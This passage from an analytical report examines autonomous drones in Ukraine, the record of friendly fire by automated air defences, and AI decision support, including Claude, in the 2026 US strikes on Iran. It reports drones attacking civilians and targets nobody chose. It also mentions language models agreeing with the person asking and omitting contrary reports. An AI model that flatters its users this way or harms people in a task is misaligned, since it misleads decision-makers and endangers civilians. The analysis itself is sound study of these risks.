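If ten drones search the same area and can't communicate, they may all dive on the same truck. If each drone picked at random from ten trucks, they would hit only six or seven different trucks on average. CNAS allowed for this in its Taiwan calculation by giving each drone only a 50 percent chance of hitting a ship that nothing else had hit.

Planners can reduce the waste by giving each drone its own strip of ground before launch. They can also let the drones share targets over short-range radio and have software divide up the work in flight, but the enemy may jam that radio too. In a third method, the drones track one another with their cameras and need no radio.

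CSIS thinks the V2U may use cameras in this way. Six or seven of the drones fly in formation with distinctive markings painted on their wings. When air defences hit one, the others scatter and regroup. CSIS acknowledges that the role of the markings is an inference from images. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the drone "may have a swarm capability".

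According to a May 2025 report, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked. CSIS interprets this as a decision by the group. A simpler explanation is that seven drones running the same program could all turn towards the same crowd without exchanging any information. In either case, if the report is right, the drones attacked a target that nobody had chosen for them.

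### The V2U and the "Terminator" drones

Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself and that Russian forces were actively using it on the Sumy front (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2Us that Ukraine recovered that June and July contained mobile-network modems, so operators may still have been watching or steering them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concluded from this, and from the recognition software on the drone's Nvidia computer, that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

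Software likely chose the drone's target. The drone's recognition software is better evidence of this than its missing modem or its computer, because recognition software would have little use in a weapon that only flew to programmed coordinates. The missing modem means that nobody could stop the drone after launch, but a drone can fly to programmed coordinates without a link. The drone also needs a computer to match terrain photographs, whether or not software chooses the target.

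Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has reason to publicise Russian weapons of this kind. But Ukrainian specialists don't always conclude that a Russian weapon is acting autonomously. They told CSIS that a human pilot seemed to be steering Russia's Lancet drone in video of it hitting fast boats, although reported upgrades suggested that the drone could guide itself.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the best-known sceptical assessment, argued that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for jobs such as identifying the target, and generally some communication with that operator. It is slightly out of date because it appeared months before Ukraine recovered V2Us that had no modems.

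The evidence for Ukraine's "Terminator" drones is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew without a connection to a pilot. He said of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed". According to him, people later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his statements are the only evidence for these deaths.

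McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected their own targets, because reports describe them as preprogrammed. That doubt is justified if the Ukrainians programmed in the coordinates of a Russian position. But if they programmed only the flight to the search area, as the Czech account suggests, the software still had to find the soldiers and the truck.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. But in July 2026, after leaving office, Fedorov said Ukraine had tested a drone in Russian-occupied Crimea that chose its own targets without a radio link. Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and McAuliffe adds that Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone. In an interview published the same month and summarised in NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, Fedorov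 still described autonomous systems that attack targets as the next stage of the war.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a group of about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One of them, a Molniya, failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026) describes the investigation in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

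Ukrainian investigators said the drones in these attacks had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The computer from the July strike wasn't encrypted, so investigators could see its terrain images for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks. This drone is a more advanced Molniya than the mass-produced version, which needs an operator to mark the target. However, Meduza, an independent Russian news site, points out that the wreckage in the newspaper's article came from other drones, not the one that killed the three people.

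Accounts differ on how autonomous the drone was. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it was fully autonomous. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, the commander in Zaporizhzhia, told the newspaper that "machines are making decisions to strike". In Salon, McAuliffe calls the drone's method a "less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" than the V2U's, because people selected the petrol station and software picked only the exact point to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool" trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

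Both sides accept that people chose the station and software chose the tanks. Whether that makes the weapon autonomous depends on what the drone would have done if there had been no tanks at the station. If it would have crashed into the station anyway, the operators had selected the target and the software only refined the aim. If it would have searched for a propane tank behind a nearby house, the station was only where the search began, and the drone was an autonomous weapon. The investigators may be able to tell from the code which it would have done, but the public reports don't settle the question.

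The drone crashed before it reached any target, so better target recognition wouldn't have saved the three people who died. If it had flown perfectly, it would probably have hit propane tanks at a civilian petrol station, as its operators wanted. Local officials say Russia has repeatedly aimed these test drones at petrol stations and military recruitment offices.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. But according to CSIS's study of Russian drones, Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". The earlier cases may have weaker documentation.

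### Has anyone fielded full onboard autonomy?

Bondar and her colleague Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy* that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the weapon itself. They say Russia has come closest. Later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" and "true end-to-end edge autonomy" mean different things.

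The standard in the first statement is a machine that receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route, target and method of attack. The V2U drone doesn't clearly meet that standard, because people plan its mission, load its terrain photographs and train it to recognise the kinds of object it looks for. The claim is therefore defensible by that standard.

Under the American definition, an autonomous weapon only has to select and attack targets by itself, however much planning people did beforehand. The V2Us without modems probably do this, so the claim is probably wrong under the definition that *Defining Autonomy* itself quotes. This lower standard is also more useful for judging the danger to people on the ground, because a drone can pick the wrong truck even if it can't plan its own route.

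McAuliffe thinks drones with any autonomous functions are only a small percentage of the millions that Russia and Ukraine have used. A working link is still very valuable. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told AP in *Ukraine’s push to cripple Russia in Crimea is just getting started* (2026) that wherever Starlink satellite internet reaches in Crimea, his units need an average of three drones to destroy even the most heavily defended target. Russia and Ukraine have had more than four years to record each other's vehicles and retrain their software, and they still leave most choices of target to a person. A country that plans to use autonomous drones on the first day of a war would be relying on software developed with much less combat experience.

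## What does the record of automated air defences show?

Automated air defences have been used much more in combat than small drones with recognition software. Armies and navies let software fire at incoming missiles decades before such drones existed, and official inquiries have examined several of the worst mistakes in detail.

Engineers automated air defence first because crews have so little time. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the waves until it is about 28 km from a radar mounted 20 metres up. At 300 metres a second, the missile then arrives in about 93 seconds, and at three times that speed, in about 31. In that time, the crew has to notice the missile, identify it, get permission to fire and launch an interceptor, which needs time to fly out. If six missiles arrive together, people can't do all this for each one.

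The targets also suited simple software, because a ballistic missile comes down steeply at several times the speed of sound and no airliner does. Cruise missiles and drones are harder to distinguish from crewed aircraft, because many cruise missiles fly about as fast as an airliner and some attack drones about as fast as a light aircraft.

### From a radar echo to a launch

An air-defence radar turns repeated echoes from an object into a track, a running record of the object's position, height, speed and course. Software compares the track with rules that engineers wrote beforehand. A simplified rule might label an object a ballistic missile if it is moving very fast, descending steeply and on course to land inside the defended area.

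Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air-defence system, can distinguish types of missile and predict where they will land. It displays the results as icons on the operator's screen, according to MIT Technology Review. This saves time, but if the system misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, the operator has few ways to notice the error.

The main safeguard for friendly aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender sends a coded radio question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded answer. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or the aircraft may be civilian.

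In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order the launch. In automatic mode, with a human on the loop, the computer launches at tracks that meet its rules unless the operator stops it. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, offers a similar choice, and the captain can set in advance which kinds of track the ship may attack without a further order. Aegis also sends an IFF query automatically before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it receives a friendly reply, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on a later accident.

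Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx are the last layer of a ship's defence. They have their own radar and reach only about 1.5 km, which a missile at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. In automatic mode, they fire at any object whose speed and course fit those of an incoming missile. The crew's main decision is when to switch that mode on, which depends partly on whether friendly helicopters are nearby.

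### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The United States and its allies brought about 60 Patriot fire units to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, reported that Patriot crews fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Data from other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board conceded that the missiles were fairly slow and stayed in one piece, unlike the Scuds that had broken up in flight in 1991. But their short range made them harder to intercept, as did the need to hit them high up in case they carried chemicals.

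Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, in the first days of the war. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Patriot's role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, with no general role against aircraft, but crews were allowed to protect their own radars.

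The two governments stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures, as Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted at the time. The British defence ministry accepted that IFF had failed, but also described the American troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" (quoted in The Register, 2004). The troops also lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. The two accounts are compatible. The transponder fault removed one safeguard and the Patriot system misclassified the aircraft, so the crew was the last safeguard and had little information with which to check the classification.

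On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The reason for this error is less clear, because the board said it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The human part is easier to trace, because an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

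The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft mostly lacked the links and software to share data, though people tended to assume that they shared it. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak connection even to its own battalion. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems also performed very badly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed them, because the same failures had appeared in many training exercises.

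Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000. But those two aircraft were 18 percent of the eleven objects that these accounts describe Patriot crews firing at. The two rates differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. An error rate of one in a million would still produce two shootdowns in two million observations.

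The board blamed part of this on a mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq only nine missiles arrived in 30 days. The board recommended more operator control, better IFF, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### Two airliners

In two cases where air defences shot down airliners, people made the decision to fire, so giving operators more control is not a complete answer.

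On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner approached. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system was measuring the aircraft correctly. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew read the data as showing it descending towards them at fighter speed. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired when it was 9 miles away.

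Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part. The crew had expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation. The inquiry also faulted one officer for passing information to the captain without checking it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, said Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight, a standard that required evidence that an unidentified airliner near a battle was harmless.

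The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 was not purely human error, since correct data is of little use if a frightened crew can easily misread it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the screens that displayed information about approaching targets. Nobody faced discipline, and the defence secretary withdrew an administrative censure when he approved the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

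The second airliner was Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qassem Suleimani, and its air defences then waited for an American counter-attack. A few hours later, a unit near Tehran fired two missiles at the airliner shortly after take-off, and all 176 people on board died.

Iran's civil aviation authority attributed the shooting down of UIA Flight 752 to a chain of errors. Soldiers had moved the missile unit at 04:54 and failed to realign its direction system, so every object on the screen appeared about 105 degrees away from its true direction. The operator classified the airliner as a threat, although its transponder was working throughout. He tried to report the threat to a coordination centre, got no reply, and fired at about 06:14 without the required approval. According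 to the Iranian report, as quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752*, the airliner would have been safe if any one of these errors had not occurred.

Canada, which had many citizens and residents on the flight, set up its own inquiry. Its Forensic Team called Iran's explanation incomplete in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. The team agreed that the misalignment would have made the airliner appear to come from the southwest, where Iraq is, and not from the airport to the southeast, but thought someone should have noticed such a large error. The soldiers had about 80 minutes to find it by Iran's chronology, or six hours by the team's count, which began when the unit deployed. Four other flights had left the same airport after the unit moved, according to FlightGlobal, and Iran's account doesn't fully explain why the operator fired at the fifth.

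The Canadians put more of the blame on the commanders. Iranian units had to contact their commanders to tell hostile aircraft from civilian ones and to get approval to fire, so the Forensic Team considered it very likely that the unit and its commanders had already discussed the earlier departures. The coordination centre had civilian flight data, but *Command and Control Failures*, part of the Canadian report, notes that Iran has not shown whether the centre passed that data to the unit. On the public evidence, people set up the radar wrongly, the operator broke a rule, and the command system failed to give him the information he needed, while the software played only a small part.

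### USS Gettysburg

A later accident involved a much newer version of Aegis. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, hours after the carrier's aircraft attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis retaliated with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Gettysburg then fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they came in to land. One crew ejected just before a missile hit their jet, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

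The cruiser's IFF equipment had broken down repeatedly before the shootdown, and Link 16, the data network that would have shown the crew where friendly aircraft were, had been out for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing the investigation, reports that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems with its radar. The crew had reduced the cruiser's own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. Aegis automatically blocks fire on a friendly aircraft only if it receives and recognises the aircraft's IFF reply. A fault that loses the reply therefore also removes the block, and the person about to fire may see nothing wrong.

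The crew made the mistake worse by believing that all friendly aircraft had landed, labelling the two jets "unknown" and taking them for cruise missiles. The Navy's investigators held the captain responsible because the decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They also found that his team had been unable to help him understand the situation.

The sailors on duty didn't know that IFF was down because reports of the faults had not reached the right people. When someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was defending, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's attack.

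*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists poor joint training, a crew that failed to challenge mistakes, and a lack of cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the equipment. Naval officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The training failures were real, but another crew could have seen the same faulty picture on its screens.

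Aegis had also done its main job well. Air Force Times cites a Navy chart showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy's ships and aircraft since October 2023, and no US warship is publicly known to have taken a hit. (A German frigate had its own near miss in February 2024, when it fired at an American drone. A radar malfunction saved the drone, according to Business Insider.)

An air defence can also fail by not responding to an attack. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an Army report which found that no radar had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. About 20 minutes earlier, a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear. Faster software wouldn't have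 helped, because it can't classify an object that the sensors have missed.

### What carries over to newer systems

Several of these accidents happened soon after fighting began, which matters for any system used on the first day of a war. A Patriot crew shot down the Tornado within days of the invasion, the Iranian operator fired within hours of his country's missile attack, and Gettysburg fired within hours of the carrier's first strikes on Yemen. The crews were tense, had just moved or just met, and had had little time to find out which equipment didn't work. The Vincennes accident, however, came late in the long Iran-Iraq war. No one has comparable counts of how often defences correctly held fire in the first week and in the tenth.

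Bad inputs, like those from the misaligned Iranian radar, are just as dangerous to learned systems. A drone with excellent recognition software will still search the wrong street if somebody loads the wrong map. Newer systems will also meet far more harmless objects than real targets, and are probably more likely than air defences to confuse the two, because an aircraft rarely moves like a ballistic missile, whereas an army truck may look exactly like a baker's. A drone that wrongly attacked one harmless object in 20,000 would be far more accurate than the better of the two invented recognition programs described earlier, which raised a false alarm on one in 1,000.

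Safe corridors are harder to copy for attack drones. An air-defence unit protects a known place, and its own side can tell pilots which route to take home, but an attack drone searches for targets among people who don't know where it is searching.

Most of these defences follow written rules, which is their largest difference from learned recognition programs. After an accident, engineers can run the recorded track through the rules, see which one it met, and tighten that rule. The British investigators of the Tornado's loss could argue that Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. A learned recognition program has no written rules for engineers to inspect. They can test it on more pictures and retrain it, but retraining may also change its answers on pictures it used to get right.

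Written rules are easier to inspect, but people may still not find a fault in time. The Navy had operated Aegis for about four decades before it discovered some of the faults, and by then more than 30 of its ships had been in combat.

The board's advice to give operators more control also carries over, but only in part. Operators can catch a wrong classification if they have time and a source of information besides the icon on the screen. Without these, they may accept what the machine shows them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias and have tested in experiments. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake and disbelieved correct information from the machine. A program that compared the airliner's height over successive seconds would have shown that it was climbing.

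## What does AI decision support do in the first hours of a war?

At 3:38 p.m. Washington time on Friday 27 February 2026, US Central Command received President Trump's final order to attack Iran. The attack began less than ten hours later, at 9:45 a.m. on Saturday in Tehran. Cyber and space units disrupted Iran's communications and sensors, more than 100 aircraft took off, and the Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian naval forces. Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) reproduces the 2 March briefing in which General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this account. He said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Israel separately attacked hundreds of targets in the first two days.

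American staffs used a decision-support system called the Maven Smart System to help plan these strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. If that is right, Maven was probably the most important system on the first day of the war. But the figures people quote for Maven measure different things, and few are counts of strikes.

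### From raw data to an approved strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data company, then built the Maven Smart System around a digital map. Every combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) now has the system, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project.

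Maven first brings together data such as drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, which analysts used to look up in separate systems. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, those figures mean the same people could do 33 times as much analysis if software did all the collecting, even if it couldn't recognise objects in the images. A good part of the time Maven saves may therefore have little to do with AI.

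Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel and a satellite photographs it. A computer-vision model, the same kind of recognition software that some drones carry, draws a yellow box around the truck in the picture. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the map also shows friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones outlined in blue. An analyst then confirms or corrects the yellow box's label.

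The launcher can then go on a shared target list with its coordinates and supporting data. Other staff can rank it against other targets and, after a strike, add a damage assessment.

Next, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and launchers that could hit the truck. It compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. Time matters because the truck may soon be back in its tunnel. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven also proposes the direction of attack and the munition.

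People still make the decision to approve. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a process in which each request passes through the chain of command and then to the unit that will fire. But people do less of the work before that decision. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the staff she observed in 2023 and 2024 had a person involved at six points in their cycle. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor.

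### What did Claude add?

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to the government's classified networks, and Claude has since powered Maven's language features. An analyst can upload documents and ask questions about them, and another feature helps staff with the slow paperwork of sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns over time and help develop courses of action.

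Reports of what Claude did in Iran differ. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Washington Post's sources said Maven, with Claude inside it, provided targets and priorities in real time, according to a partial reprint in The News, *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates, according to The Decoder. But Manson says that language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision and weren't finding targets through computer vision.

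These accounts are compatible if "target identification" includes work with text. Claude could read intercepted messages and intelligence reports, find a building that several of them mention, and flag it as a possible headquarters. The coordinates might already be in Maven's database. The Post describes the whole system, so its account doesn't show that Claude produced the coordinates.

Officials have confirmed some of this. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that on 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but named none. He said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Stanley later said the operation had used Maven for strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days". Maven can search intelligence reports, summarise them and draft possible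 courses of action, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

The spokesperson also said that peak daily use of Maven's language tools rose 4,425 percent, or about 45-fold, and at one point reached roughly 20 billion tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Staff were clearly using language models heavily during the war, but a token count doesn't show whether they used them to choose targets or write emails, and the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

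Claude's place in Maven is also fairly well established, because Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that his company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. Accounts of what Claude did in Iran come from unnamed sources. In the first days of the war, the Soufan Center (2026) called its use inside Maven only "likely". Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude just before the attack, in a dispute over limits on its use, but Semafor reported on 4 March that the military had kept using it.

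### What do the throughput figures count?

The most quoted figures come from an official at the NGA. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that computer vision raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, more carefully describes this as the number of targets the system could "process". Processing includes checking a location or rejecting a candidate, so a processed target is not necessarily bombed.

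US forces never came close to striking 5,000 targets a day in Iran. At that rate, the staff could have processed all 13,000 targets in under three days. If the official's figure is right, something other than target processing must have limited the campaign. Possible limits include the supply of aircraft and bombs, the number of places worth hitting, and the time commanders needed to approve attacks. The fivefold gain from Claude therefore can't have produced a fivefold increase in strikes.

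CSIS's claim about the first day has the same weakness. CSIS applies a tenfold increase to targets struck, but the figure seems to be an anonymous official's estimate of how computer vision affected processing. None of these accounts explains how anyone measured the rates.

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from Probasco's study of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises through which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. The exercises end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises.

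This result comes from an exercise, where targets don't hide among civilians and nobody was jamming the corps's links as Iran or China would try to in combat. Probasco also doesn't say whether "performance" meant speed, number of targets or accuracy. The 2003 cell handled time-critical targets, which appear during the fighting and may soon disappear, so the comparison is more relevant to chasing missile launchers than to preparing a list of buildings. The Army's often-quoted figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is a goal its leaders hope to reach with Maven.

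Other measures show very different gains. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, told a conference that one targeting cell had cut its time from sensing a target to attacking it "from hours to minutes" in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). With help from computer vision, analysts looked through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. The same software may save hours for a small cell with one urgent target but helps much less at an agency that still needs people to look at most images.

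The figure of 13,000 in 38 days counts strikes, or at least targets struck, and averages 342 a day. But Caine and Stanley gave their totals without saying whether an air base with twenty buildings is one target or twenty, so comparing them with totals from earlier wars is risky. Stanley's statement also doesn't mean that Maven found all 13,000. The total would include a target that a human analyst found years earlier if staff used Maven to plan the strike.

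### How much of the first day's list existed already?

American planners probably chose most of the targets before the war began, though the Pentagon hasn't published a figure. Caine called the attack the result of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against this set of targets. He also said US forces had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets" in the first 57 hours. American planners normally take 72 hours to prepare a day's air sorties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Trump gave his final order less than ten hours before the attack, and by then crews were rehearsing their missions for the last time.

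A White House count from April includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Many of these are fixed sites that planners can list in peacetime. Missile launchers and senior commanders are much harder to plan for. Staffs call any they have not selected in advance "dynamic" targets.

The first day is poor evidence for AI's effect on speed because planners may have prepared most of the targets beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had 900 targets ready and found another 100 during the day, for a total of 1,000. The NGA official put the rate before computer vision at fewer than 100 a day, without saying how many fewer. A staff with no AI that found only 20 new targets would still have reached 920, provided it had enough aircraft and missiles. Manson also says that the 1,000 "doesn't have to be because of AI".

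However, AI may have helped make a list that was drawn up before the war. Central Command had been using Maven for years, and its staff could have used it to find sites, update their coordinates and pair them with weapons long before February. In that case, Maven's main contribution to the first day came before that day. Maven may also have helped on the day itself. Caine said the Americans timed their daylight attack around an Israeli "trigger event", so their plan may have needed late changes, and Maven is good at showing which aircraft can reach which target. That is a guess, because no official has described how staffs used Maven that morning.

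The later weeks are better evidence that AI made a difference. After the first day, US forces struck about 12,000 more targets in 37 days, or 324 a day. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, gives 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. If a staff without computer vision could add only 100 targets a day, it would have added 3,800 in 38 days and would have needed at least 9,200 on its list beforehand to reach 13,000. A list that long is possible for a country the size of Iran, but it is more likely that staffs found thousands of targets during the war and that Maven helped them do it faster. This argument still depends on the anonymous official's estimate.

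The daily rate also fell as the war went on. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 11,000 by 28 March, which leaves roughly 2,000 for the last nine days, or about 220 a day. This may be partly because there was less left to hit. Trump reportedly said as early as 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target".

More strikes don't necessarily bring a country closer to its aims. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, accepts that AI increased the speed and scale of the bombing but finds that it didn't lead to strategic success. He compares the target totals to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a poor measure of how the war was going.

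Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza raises a similar problem. Jon Bateman, the former Pentagon official who interviewed Manson, thinks it gave the Israeli military more targets than it could responsibly process. He gave no figures, and Caine didn't say what software Israel used for its targets in Iran. But in a long war like the one in Gaza, a staff uses up its prepared list and depends more and more on new targets, so software that proposes targets quickly probably matters more there than on the first day of a war, when the staff has a list that took years to make.

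### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Nordot reports that the object was a tank and that Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow. Maven was trained mostly on images of deserts, which would have been a handicap in Ukraine but perhaps less of one in much of Iran.

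These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, so nobody can work out from them what share of the yellow boxes is wrong.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, higher figure of about 80 percent for the first version, a week into combat trials in the Middle East. That version had the easier job of picking out people, vehicles and types of building in video from a small drone, so the higher figure doesn't mean Maven got worse. But in Manson's account of early trials in Somalia, the software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. If 80 percent was the rate per frame, a label would disappear from about one frame in five, or several times a second. Later, after someone had helped the analysts adjust the software, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom they had all missed.

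Maven has very likely improved since 2024. Engineers worked with the 18th Airborne Corps in 90-day cycles, and when soldiers noticed that the algorithms were less accurate in bad weather, they had the developers fix the problem. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staffs had companies retrain the software overnight on pictures of the Russian tanks outside Kyiv. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" but gives no newer accuracy rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven performed in Iran.

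These percentages are for recognising objects in images, so they don't cover language models. Manson mentions that language models tend to agree with the person asking. If an officer asks Claude for evidence that a building is a headquarters, it might collect everything that supports the idea and leave out a report that the army has moved away. An analyst can reject a wrong yellow box by looking at the picture, but to find a missing report she would have to search the files herself.

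Recognition rates matter less for fixed sites, which probably made up most of the first day's target list. Computer vision can identify a building, and perhaps its fence and car park, but it often can't tell who uses the building now. The map can presumably outline a school in blue only if somebody has recorded it as a school. For fixed sites, including the school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day, accuracy depended mainly on whether people had kept the records up to date.

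## Why was a school struck on the first day of the Iran war?

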